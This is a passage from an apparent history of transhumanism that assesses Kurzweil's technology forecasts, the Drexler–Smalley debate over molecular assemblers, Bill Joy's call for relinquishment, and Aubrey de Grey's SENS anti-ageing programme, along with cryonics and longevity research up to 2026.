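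Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewellery, speak to foreigners through translating telephones, and drive long distances on intelligent roads, while the economy kept expanding. He predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and virtual reality would convincingly imitate touch.

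In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI and put the Singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions that by 2029 an AI would be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people would have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

The futurist John Smart held the first Accelerating Change conference at Stanford University in September 2003, with tickets at $395, or $150 for students. "Progress itself accelerates," he told Nanotechnology Now (2003), a news site, and he described acceleration as a basic feature of how any complex system evolves. His organisation, soon renamed the Acceleration Studies Foundation, aimed at technologists, executives and officials more than at committed transhumanists. Speakers at the 2004 conference included Doug Engelbart, who invented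 the computer mouse, and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler. The foundation put its community at 3,200 people in *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004) and at 3,100 in *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), so it was not growing.

### How the predictions scored

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct" (together 86%), 17 as partly correct, and 3 as wrong.

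In early 2013 the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong published a more independent test, *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers gave 42% of their grades to the two "true" categories and 46% to the two "false" ones. A second group, recruited by a colleague through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false.

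Much of the gap between 86% and these figures comes from how generously the predictions are read. Kurzweil counted an iPod pinned to a blouse as a personal computer embedded in clothing. He cited image sensors to defend his claim that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He also counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was likely to come true within a few years, since he had made his forecasts by decade.

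Kurzweil's score also depends on how an assessor divides the text into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. If those count as two predictions, the first is a miss and the second a hit, though the second required no theory of technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his claim that computers would disappear by 2010, made in a 2005 talk that Amy Marcott's *Prediction* summarises for MIT alumni. If "disappear" only means that people carry small computers in their pockets, the claim was already true of some of his audience when he made it.

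Kurzweil's economic forecast for 2009 was one of his clear misses. He had predicted that accelerating returns would produce continued expansion, but 2009 was the worst year for the world economy in decades. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong, and *The New Atlantis*, a journal critical of transhumanism, highlighted the economic failure from his review.

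Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, and that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He admitted that the comparison with chance was a subjective impression, because nobody can say how often a random prediction of this sort would come true. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in how to judge AI forecasts.

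Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, about half of the grades were a plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about lifelike virtual presence or touch, and they graded all five false. Kurzweil did better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use in the late 2010s, and neural networks, which he had expected to be everywhere, were in wide use by then. This fits the suggestion that he often predicted the right developments but expected them too early. Those timing errors still count against his law of accelerating returns, because its main purpose was to predict dates.

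### Clock speeds and curve-fitting

As Kurzweil described Moore's law, chipmakers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, and the circuits also ran twice as fast because the electrons had less distance to travel.

Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005. Until then, engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, so a faster chip gave off no more heat per square millimetre. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer cut the voltage much, and higher speeds produced more heat than engineers could remove. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, and the company cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz version. The fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz, whereas doubling every two years would have brought them to nearly 8,000 by late 2026.

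This hurt Kurzweil's forecast less than it might seem, because chipmakers used their extra transistors to build processors that do many calculations in parallel. The number of calculations per dollar, which is what he had plotted, therefore kept growing exponentially. But the growth rate did not itself rise exponentially, as he had predicted. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Kurzweil's equation requires a doubling time of about one year over that period, and falling.

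Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's figure for the brain in about 2012, two years late. His forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy missed by much more. A top graphics card of late 2022 cost $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, roughly 400 times fewer than the forecast required at that price. Kurzweil had assumed that simpler calculations would be enough for neural networks, and counting those narrows the gap to a factor of about 50. He had written that even large errors in his estimate of the brain would shift the dates by only a few years. That holds if computing power doubles every year, because a factor of 50 then takes less than six years to make up, but it takes fourteen if power doubles every two and a half years.

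Engineers could see the heat problem coming, but Kurzweil's method could not detect it because he studied the shape of the curve without examining what produced it. He claimed, on the basis of four earlier transitions, that a new technology always arrives when the old one reaches its limits. Those transitions are some evidence for his claim, but they give little basis for predicting whether the fifth will come on time.

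Fisher and Severini point out that the American historian Henry Adams had already extended a curve this way. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* makes a different objection. If progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5 and so on, the fifteenth doubling comes within about 28 years and takes about eight hours, which is absurd. The arithmetic is right, but the objection only applies to claims that each doubling takes half as long as the last. Yudkowsky's sum in "Staring into the Singularity" had that form. Kurzweil's equation for computing doesn't, and he said that growth would stay finite.

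The most important objection for AI was that computing power isn't intelligence. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote that chips could get faster without getting smarter. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that machines were already getting smarter. In his essay on the law, he agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. He wrote that by 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections.

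### Human-level AI by 2029

The 2029 forecast has held up better than most of the others. Kurzweil tied it to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a strict version, with two-hour interviews, by 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when researchers told it to adopt a persona, but those conversations lasted only five minutes.

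By late 2026 AI could do much more than hold a conversation. That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI had released the proofs. AI agents also often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Epoch AI reported the same month that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. So AI can't yet do "everything that any human being can do". With three years left, the date looks reasonable, which few AI researchers would have said in 2005.

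AI has approached human level by a different route from the one Kurzweil described. Developers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and made up for slower progress in chips by spending far more on them. Nobody has copied a human brain, and no robots travel through capillaries. This supports his broad view that enough computing power would make human-level AI possible, but not his forecast of double-exponential growth, because doubling times never became as short as it required.

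### Drexler's assembler

Kurzweil's brain-scanning robots would have required something like Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. Drexler first proposed guiding chemical reactions by mechanical positioning in a 1981 paper, five years before *Engines of Creation*. He gave the detailed physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid react when they happen to collide in the right way. An assembler would bring them together mechanically, which Drexler called mechanosynthesis. In one reaction he proposed, a tool carries a carbon atom, attached by a double bond, to a strained part of the workpiece, where the atom inserts itself. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one half of the double bond and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind.

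A moving part made a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so a factory of such parts would produce a million times as much for its weight. Self-copying would be quick too. In an example from *Engines of Creation*, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so one machine becomes about 69 billion after 36 doublings, in ten hours.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

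The same arithmetic frightened Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, after he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves, so a single replicator can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, but individuals or small groups with the right knowledge might be able to misuse the new technologies.

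Joy's main example for nanotechnology was "gray goo". Drexler had warned that tough artificial replicators might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, but in 1999 one of them told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

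Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system of tiny machines to destroy dangerous replicators. Joy thought such a shield might attack the biosphere. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, and an oath for scientists and engineers.

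Joy's best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international ban in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then broke it with a huge secret weapons programme. Joy also conceded that the new technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them for commercial reasons.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted the dangers but thought Joy wanted to give up too much. He argued that nanotechnology comes from thousands of separate projects to make things smaller, so there is no single programme to stop, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers would agree not to build anything that could replicate in the natural environment, and would design replicators that need instructions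 from a secure central server, so that a machine that escaped could not multiply. This protects against accidents but does little to stop someone from deliberately building a replicator without the safeguard. Kurzweil relied on policing, surveillance and technical defences against such deliberate misuse.

In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up dangerous technologies, and that a partial ban would leave responsible countries defenceless while others developed them. He concluded that open societies should develop them faster. He also argued that delay would mean more deaths, calling ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity".

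More's practical argument resembles Yudkowsky's earlier argument against slowing nanotechnology and has the same weakness, because a ban that eventually fails may still delay the technology for a useful time. But More also disagreed with Joy about values. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress and found mere survival inadequate. Few people outside the movement would accept that trade, and arguing about whether a ban would work can't settle that disagreement.

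Joy, Kurzweil and More all assumed that the technologies were coming. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid questioned such forecasts in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. In a later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that technological prophets miss how society redirects a technology as it develops. This is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts, but it offers less reassurance about a replicator that could spread in days, since society would have no time to adjust.

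### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley of Rice University was the most prominent scientist to say that assemblers were impossible. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

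Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduces the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that larger building blocks make the problem worse because they have more atoms to control. Drexler had the stronger argument on the original point, and Smalley mostly moved on to another objection.

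Smalley argued that enzyme-like assemblers would need water and could build little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", because enzymes can't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. He said assemblers that don't use water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. He overstated enzymes' need for water, since Alexander Klibanov at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. But he was right that no known enzyme builds anything like a silicon chip.

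Drexler then explained that he had cited enzymes only to show that precise chemistry is possible without fingers. His factories would be dry machines with conveyors and positioning arms under computer control, and would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of free robots. The machinery would prevent most side reactions by keeping unwanted molecules apart, and with well-chosen ingredients it could carry out a million or more steps per second with very few errors.

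Smalley's last letter contains his strongest argument. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. As molecules react, many atoms shift at once, and a robot arm that moves in a few directions can't steer all of them. Drexler had said that if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer should choose a different reaction. Smalley replied that the list of reactions that worked reliably might be very short. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

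Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled how long the list of suitable reactions is. Drexler's calculations suggested that such reactions exist, but he had no working device. Smalley knew from his experience as a chemist how often reactions go wrong, though this didn't prove that the list is too short to be useful. Drexler's side had a little experimental evidence, which fell far short of demonstrating a factory. Also in 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone.

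Supporters of each side thought they had won. Drexler's organisation, later called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, announced that Smalley now agreed that assemblers could do precise chemistry with enzyme-like tools, but he had agreed only if they worked in something like water. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would help to end poverty and disease by the 2020s.

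### The American programme and what people have built

By then the word "nanotechnology" had largely lost the meaning Drexler gave it. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton launched in 2000 and Smalley had campaigned for, defined the field by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That definition covers much chemistry, materials science and electronics unrelated to assemblers. Researchers in those areas had good reason to distance themselves from the idea of gray goo, which might have scared off the public and the politicians who funded their work.

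The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers who praised nanotechnology's industrial potential had in mind Drexler's molecular manufacturing rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. Two days after the Drexler–Smalley exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law that put the programme on a permanent footing, but it did not set up a project to build assemblers. It provided only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them.

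A National Research Council committee published that study in 2006. It found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions Drexler's systems could carry out, their error rates or their speed, and it recommended experiments to find out. No large American programme to build an assembler followed, so the absence of a working one is weaker evidence against Drexler than if many people had tried and failed. Still, if the idea had been as close to practical as Joy believed in 2000, companies and other governments would have had strong reasons to pursue it.

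The nanotechnology that governments did fund has been useful. It includes better catalysts and coatings, and the fatty nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient of some Covid-19 vaccines into cells. Chemists have also built simple molecular machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular ring that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them, like a very slow and limited ribosome. Researchers can also fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins.

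Most of this work happens in liquid and with soft materials, as Smalley would have expected. It also resembles the first stage of the route Drexler sketched in 2003, in which molecular machines in solution would build more precise ones. Nobody has completed the later stages. By late 2026 there was no general-purpose assembler, no desktop factory and no machine of this kind that could copy itself. The technology that was supposed to repair cryonics patients did not exist either, nor did the weapons for the war that Yudkowsky had wanted to get ahead of by 2010.

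## The campaign against ageing and death, 2000–2015

Drexler's machines, which nobody had built, were meant to clear the damage of old age out of the body. Aubrey de Grey thought that ordinary biotechnology could soon do much of the same work. He was a computer scientist by training who worked in the genetics department at Cambridge University. From 2000 he put together a programme called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. ("Senescence" is the technical word for ageing, and it is negligible when it is too slow to detect.) SENS gave transhumanists a plan for ending ageing that didn't depend on assemblers.

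### Repairing damage instead of slowing metabolism

Most researchers who hoped to postpone ageing wanted to adjust metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body running. Their best evidence came from calorie restriction. Yeast, worms, flies and rodents all live longer when fed less, and several laboratories were looking for drugs that would make the body respond as if food were short.

In *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, de Grey (2006) argued that this would do little for people. The extra time came to roughly six months to a year in every species studied, so longer-lived species gained proportionally less. He proposed leaving metabolism alone and repairing the damage it causes. This damage occurs throughout life, yet people stay healthy until about middle age, so the body must be able to tolerate a certain amount. If doctors could periodically bring the damage back below that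 threshold, the body would keep working, even if nobody fully understood how the damage arose.

De Grey listed seven kinds of damage and proposed a treatment for each.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die or shrink, and the body doesn't replace them | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
| "Senescent" cells stop dividing but stay in the tissue and harm their neighbours | Kill them |
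| Changes to the DNA in the cell nucleus, or to the chemical marks that control genes, cause cancer | Remove the genes that cells use to lengthen telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, so that no tumour can keep growing |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Put working copies of 13 mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
| Waste builds up inside cells | Supply enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
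| Waste builds up between cells, such as the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease | Get the immune system to clear it |
| Chemical bonds form between proteins outside cells and stiffen the tissue | Drugs that break the bonds |

De Grey's proposed treatment for cancer was by far the most drastic. It would remove the genes that cancer cells need to lengthen their telomeres. Healthy stem cells need those genes too, so a patient without them would slowly run out of blood, skin and gut lining. De Grey proposed to replenish the stem cells about once a decade, for life.

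He also claimed the list was probably complete. It left out DNA mutations and changes in gene control that don't cause cancer, because he thought they accumulate too slowly to matter until people live several times as long as they do now. His critics disputed this more than almost anything else in the programme.

### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey expected the first treatments to remove about half of the damage and give middle-aged people roughly 30 extra years of healthy life. They would then live long enough to receive better treatments, which would keep them alive until still better ones arrived. Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress needed to keep a person's remaining life expectancy from falling as they age.

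Suppose someone can expect to live another 30 years. Each calendar year uses up one of them, but medical progress gives some time back. It gives 0.2 of a year at first, and this yearly gain rises by 0.02 every year. After *t* years, the remaining life expectancy is

*R*(*t*) = 30 − 0.8*t* + 0.01*t*²

*R* falls for 40 years, to a low of 14 years. By then the yearly gain has reached a full year, and after that *R* rises. For someone who starts with only 10 years left, *R* reaches zero after about 15.5 years, long before the turning point. A person must start with more than 16 years left to reach that point, because *R* falls by 16 years before it starts to rise.

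Two people of similar age can therefore have very different prospects. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, estimated that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. He noted that at the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. To offset that rise, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by 10% a year.

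The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on how fast progress speeds up. If the yearly gain in the example rises by 0.01 each year instead of 0.02, the person with 30 years left dies after 60 years. If the gain stays at 0.2, they die after 37.5 years.

De Grey argued that refinements follow fairly reliably once a technology has had its first breakthrough, as with flight, computers and the control of infectious disease. Flight is a mixed example, since airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. There is also reason to expect ageing to become harder to treat, because the damage left after the first treatments is the damage they couldn't fix. De Grey acknowledged this and thought that improvements would outweigh the added difficulty, but he had no way to measure either, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the same gap.

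In 2004 he thought there was a high probability of a dramatic result in mice within ten years, given about $100 million a year in funding. He expected that treatments for people would probably take at least 25 years and "could certainly" take 100. Two years later he gave first-generation human treatments a 50/50 chance of arriving within about 25 years, again subject to funding. *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), his reply to critics, was bolder about the consequences and raised the prospect of "four-digit lifespans of many people alive today".

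### The mouse prize

De Grey thought most people were in a "pro-aging trance", defending ageing because they assumed nobody could do anything about it. He believed that one laboratory result could end the trance and bring in funding. In this result, which he called "robust mouse rejuvenation", scientists would take mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan and treble the time they had left. He expected the announcement to cause "pandemonium", as people realised that they might live to benefit from similar treatments.

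In 2003 he and David Gobel, an American entrepreneur, set up the Methuselah Foundation to encourage such results with a prize. The Methuselah Mouse Prize, or M Prize, had one category for the longest-lived mouse and another for treatments that slowed ageing in middle-aged mice. Donors had contributed $1 million by March 2005, according to Live Science's *Anti-Aging Prize Tops $1 Million*. When the fund stood at $3.3 million, The Scientist's *Old mice wanted* reported that the longevity payment depended on how far a mouse beat the record of 1,819 days, and that a mouse that lived twice as long would win half of the fund.

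The Methuselah Foundation's *MPrize helped mice live longer. Now it's humans' turn* lists four winners of the prize. Andrzej Bartke won for a mouse that lived 1,819 days and had a genetic change affecting growth hormone. Stephen Spindler extended the lives of mice by 15% with calorie restriction, and Sandy Keith kept a mouse alive for 1,551 days in a nurturing environment. Dave Sharp used the drug rapamycin to extend the lives of female mice by 14% and males by 9%.

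None of the four had repaired the damage on de Grey's list. Three of them had changed growth or metabolism, the approach he thought had little to offer people. Sharp's result came from the Interventions Testing Program, a publicly funded program in which three American laboratories test drugs on genetically varied mice. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, made international headlines in 2009, according to the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, but it did not cause pandemonium.

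The foundation's best-known donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who also gave money to the Singularity Institute. In 2006 he pledged $500,000 over three years for SENS research, plus 50 cents for every dollar others gave before the end of 2009, up to $3 million. *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*, a post on the pro-life-extension blog Fight Aging!, called on readers to raise the $6 million needed to claim the full $3 million. De Grey moved the research to a separate SENS Research Foundation in 2009 and later gave it about $13 million he had inherited from his mother. Even so, it usually spent a few million dollars a year, a small fraction of the $100 million he had asked for.

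### The gerontologists' statement

In November 2005 Huber Warner, who had run the ageing biology programme at the US National Institute on Aging, and 27 other researchers published a statement against SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They agreed that research on ageing deserved more support and that medicine might one day postpone much illness. But they called every SENS proposal "exceptionally optimistic" and pointed out that none of the treatments had ever extended the life of any organism. They said some might take decades to develop, if they ever proved useful. They wanted more basic research and objected to de Grey presenting untested ideas as a plan.

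In a reply that the blogger crabsallover (2010) reposted in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, de Grey compared his critics to Lord Kelvin, who had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. He said that SENS was engineering, and that nobody blamed Henry Ford because burning petrol on each part of a car separately doesn't make it move. Likewise, if seven kinds of damage are killing you, fixing one may not keep you alive much longer. He also complained that none of the signatories had attended his recent conference, though many of the scientists who had refused to sign had.

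The car analogy answers only part of the objection. A fuel pump can't move a car by itself, but an engineer can show on a bench that it pumps fuel. The equivalent for SENS would have been to show that each repair safely removed its kind of damage from a living animal, and by 2005 researchers had not shown this for most of the repairs. De Grey was right that the combination could still work even if one treatment alone didn't extend life, but this also made the combination very hard to test until somebody had built most of it.

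### The *Technology Review* challenge

*Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had meanwhile published a sceptical profile of de Grey by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. Readers complained, and the editor, Jason Pontin, promised to find a working gerontologist to challenge the science. Several criticised SENS in private, but none would do so in public. Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* reports that in July 2005 Pontin offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could convince independent referees that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The Methuselah Foundation put up half.

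These terms favoured de Grey. A plan can deserve debate even if it is very unlikely to work, so he could win without anyone thinking he was right.

Five teams entered and three met the conditions. The judges were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the genome scientist Craig Venter, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, Anita Goel of the nanotechnology company Nanobiosym and the pathologist Vikram Kumar. In July 2006 they decided that nobody had won. In the magazine's report, which crabsallover (2010) reposted in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, Myhrvold described SENS as a collection of mostly untested hypotheses, neither proved nor disproved. He would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were correct, but thought the critics had been too quick to call them pseudoscience. Venter wrote that the critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its supporters "have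 not made a compelling case for it".

Pontin still paid his magazine's $10,000 to the team the judges thought most eloquent, led by the biologist Preston Estep. The team gave the money to a research charity. In the Live Science article *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*, Gobel called the payment "a perversion of the competition".

Estep's team rejected the verdict in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (Estep 2006), objecting that the judges had no expertise in ageing and had not checked whether de Grey's statements were true. SENS left out changes in gene control, for example, and de Grey had cited a mouse study as a sign that these changes slow down with age. Estep replied that the changes levelled off only in the study's mutant mice and kept increasing in the normal mice at every age measured. If Estep is right, de Grey misread evidence on the point most important to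 his claim that his list was complete.

De Grey was pleased with the outcome. In a statement in Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, he argued that people who had studied SENS only briefly were almost certain to doubt it, so the judges' refusal to dismiss it was all the more damaging to his opponents. This is a fair reply to anyone who had called SENS worthless. But he also attributed the judges' doubts to ignorance, even though Estep, who knew the field, doubted SENS more than they did.

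### Sirtuins and Calico

The first large sum of company money went to the approach de Grey had argued against. Extra activity of a gene called SIR2 can lengthen the life of yeast by up to 70%, according to *Antiaging Strategies and Remedies*. People have seven related genes, which make proteins called sirtuins. In 2003 the biologist David Sinclair and his colleagues reported that resveratrol, a substance in red wine, activated one of these proteins and extended the life of yeast. Sinclair co-founded Sirtris to develop stronger drugs of this kind, and the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought it in 2008 for $720 million.

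Other researchers soon found problems with the science. Researchers at Pfizer and elsewhere found that the drugs seemed to activate the sirtuin only when the test used a target molecule with a fluorescent tag. In 2011, David Gems's team in London showed that most of the reported gains in worms and flies disappeared once the comparison animals had the same genetic background. Resveratrol also failed to lengthen the lives of normally fed mice in the Interventions Testing Program. In 2013, Sinclair's group partly answered the Pfizer result by showing that the drugs do activate the sirtuin with some natural targets.

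That didn't make them useful medicines. GSK stopped a trial of Sirtris's version of resveratrol in 2010, after several patients with a blood cancer developed kidney failure. Another Sirtris drug, SRT2104, seemed safe, and a small trial found some improvement in psoriasis, but the drug didn't lower blood sugar in people with diabetes. GSK closed Sirtris's offices in 2013. None of the trials measured whether people aged more slowly.

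In September of the same year Google announced Calico, a company devoted to ageing, led by Arthur Levinson, the former head of the biotechnology firm Genentech. *Time* magazine's cover asked "Can Google solve death?" While GSK had bought drugs for particular diseases, Google was paying for open-ended research on why animals age. In 2014 it and the drug company AbbVie agreed to put up to $1.5 billion into the work, one and a half times de Grey's ten-year budget for mice.

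Calico spent much of its money on basic biology. Its scientists reported in 2018, for example, that a naked mole-rat's risk of dying hardly rises with age. Calico has not brought a treatment for ageing to market, and a drug it developed with AbbVie failed in a trial for the nerve disease ALS in early 2025.

### Cryonics and the Ted Williams affair

Cryonics was the fallback for people who expected to die before any of this worked. The largest American providers were the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute, which Robert Ettinger had founded in Michigan. Around 2000, Alcor began replacing much of the water in patients' brains with chemicals that harden into a glass, to prevent ice crystals from tearing cells apart. FM-2030, who died in July 2000, was one of the first patients it treated this way.

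Cryonics got most of its publicity from a family quarrel. The baseball player Ted Williams died in Florida in July 2002, and his son John Henry had the body flown to Alcor. Williams's eldest daughter, Bobby-Jo Ferrell, objected that his will asked for cremation. John Henry and his sister Claudia produced an oil-stained note bearing their father's signature, which said all three wanted to go into "bio-stasis". Ferrell dropped her case that December. The following summer, *Sports Illustrated*, citing an Alcor executive turned whistleblower, reported that staff had separated Williams's head from his body and that the head had cracked in storage. Arizona's legislature considered a bill to put cryonics under the state funeral board, but it failed.

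The affair made Alcor famous but had little effect on its size. It had roughly 600 members and 50 patients in 2002, and roughly 1,000 members and 140 patients in 2015. Membership grew about 4% a year, from a tiny base, during transhumanism's best years. Hal Finney, from the Extropians list, became a patient in 2014. By the mid-2020s Alcor and the Cryonics Institute each held more than 200 people, and the world total was more than 500. Nobody has revived any of them, or any adult mammal stored at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

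Researchers have made more progress on smaller problems. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota cooled rat kidneys to a glassy state, stored them for up to 100 days, and warmed them evenly with magnetic nanoparticles. The team then transplanted the kidneys into rats, and the kidneys kept the rats alive.

Another group gave up on reviving the body. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010, and it offered a prize for preserving all the connections in a brain well enough to see them under an electron microscope. The company 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. It pumped in a fixative that locks the proteins in place, then antifreeze, and then cooled the brain to −135 °C. The fixative kills every cell, so the method is useful only to someone who expects a future technology to read the brain and either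 copy the mind or rebuild it. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists for a 2025 paper, and the median estimate of the chance that such a brain would keep enough information for this was about 40%. That is surprisingly high, but it covers only whether the information survives, and nobody knows how to read it.

### Longevity research in 2025 and 2026

De Grey did eventually get to test a combination of treatments. The SENS Research Foundation dismissed him in 2021, for reasons unrelated to the science, and the next year he set up the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, de Grey describes its first study, which ran from 2023 to 2025. It began with 1,000 mice aged 18 months, which could expect to live about another year. Different groups received different combinations of four treatments:

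- rapamycin
- a drug to kill senescent cells
- gene therapy to restore telomerase, the enzyme that lengthens telomeres
- stem cells from the bone marrow of young mice

The goal was to extend the mice's lives by 12 months, which would have doubled their remaining lifespan. In 2004 de Grey had called for tripling it.

The mice fell well short of even the lower target, though LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the outcome a "qualified win". The treatments added to each other's effects. More of the mice that received all four reached old age, so they outlived the controls on average, but the oldest did not live dramatically longer. According to the blogger yabluchanskiy (2026), de Grey called the drug against senescent cells "a bust", so the study may not have been a fair test of the combination he had in mind. Rapamycin, the best established of the four, works by changing metabolism.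 LEV Foundation planned a second study for late 2025, if it could raise the money.

Companies have pursued several of the seven repairs separately. Immune clearance of waste between cells has got furthest. Antibodies that remove amyloid reached Alzheimer's patients in the 2020s. In the main trial of one, lecanemab, patients declined about 27% more slowly over 18 months. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic found that genetically engineered mice lived about a quarter longer when a drug kept killing their senescent cells. In people, however, the first such drug to reach a mid-sized trial did no better than a placebo against arthritis of the knee. Funding for the leading drug for breaking bonds between proteins had run out by 2009. Nobody has tried to remove telomere-lengthening genes from a whole person, and nobody is likely to soon.

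The biggest investments now go to cell reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell, largely by resetting the chemical marks that control its genes. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised function and may form a tumour. In partial reprogramming, researchers try to stop the process early, so that an old skin cell becomes a young skin cell. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion to work on this.

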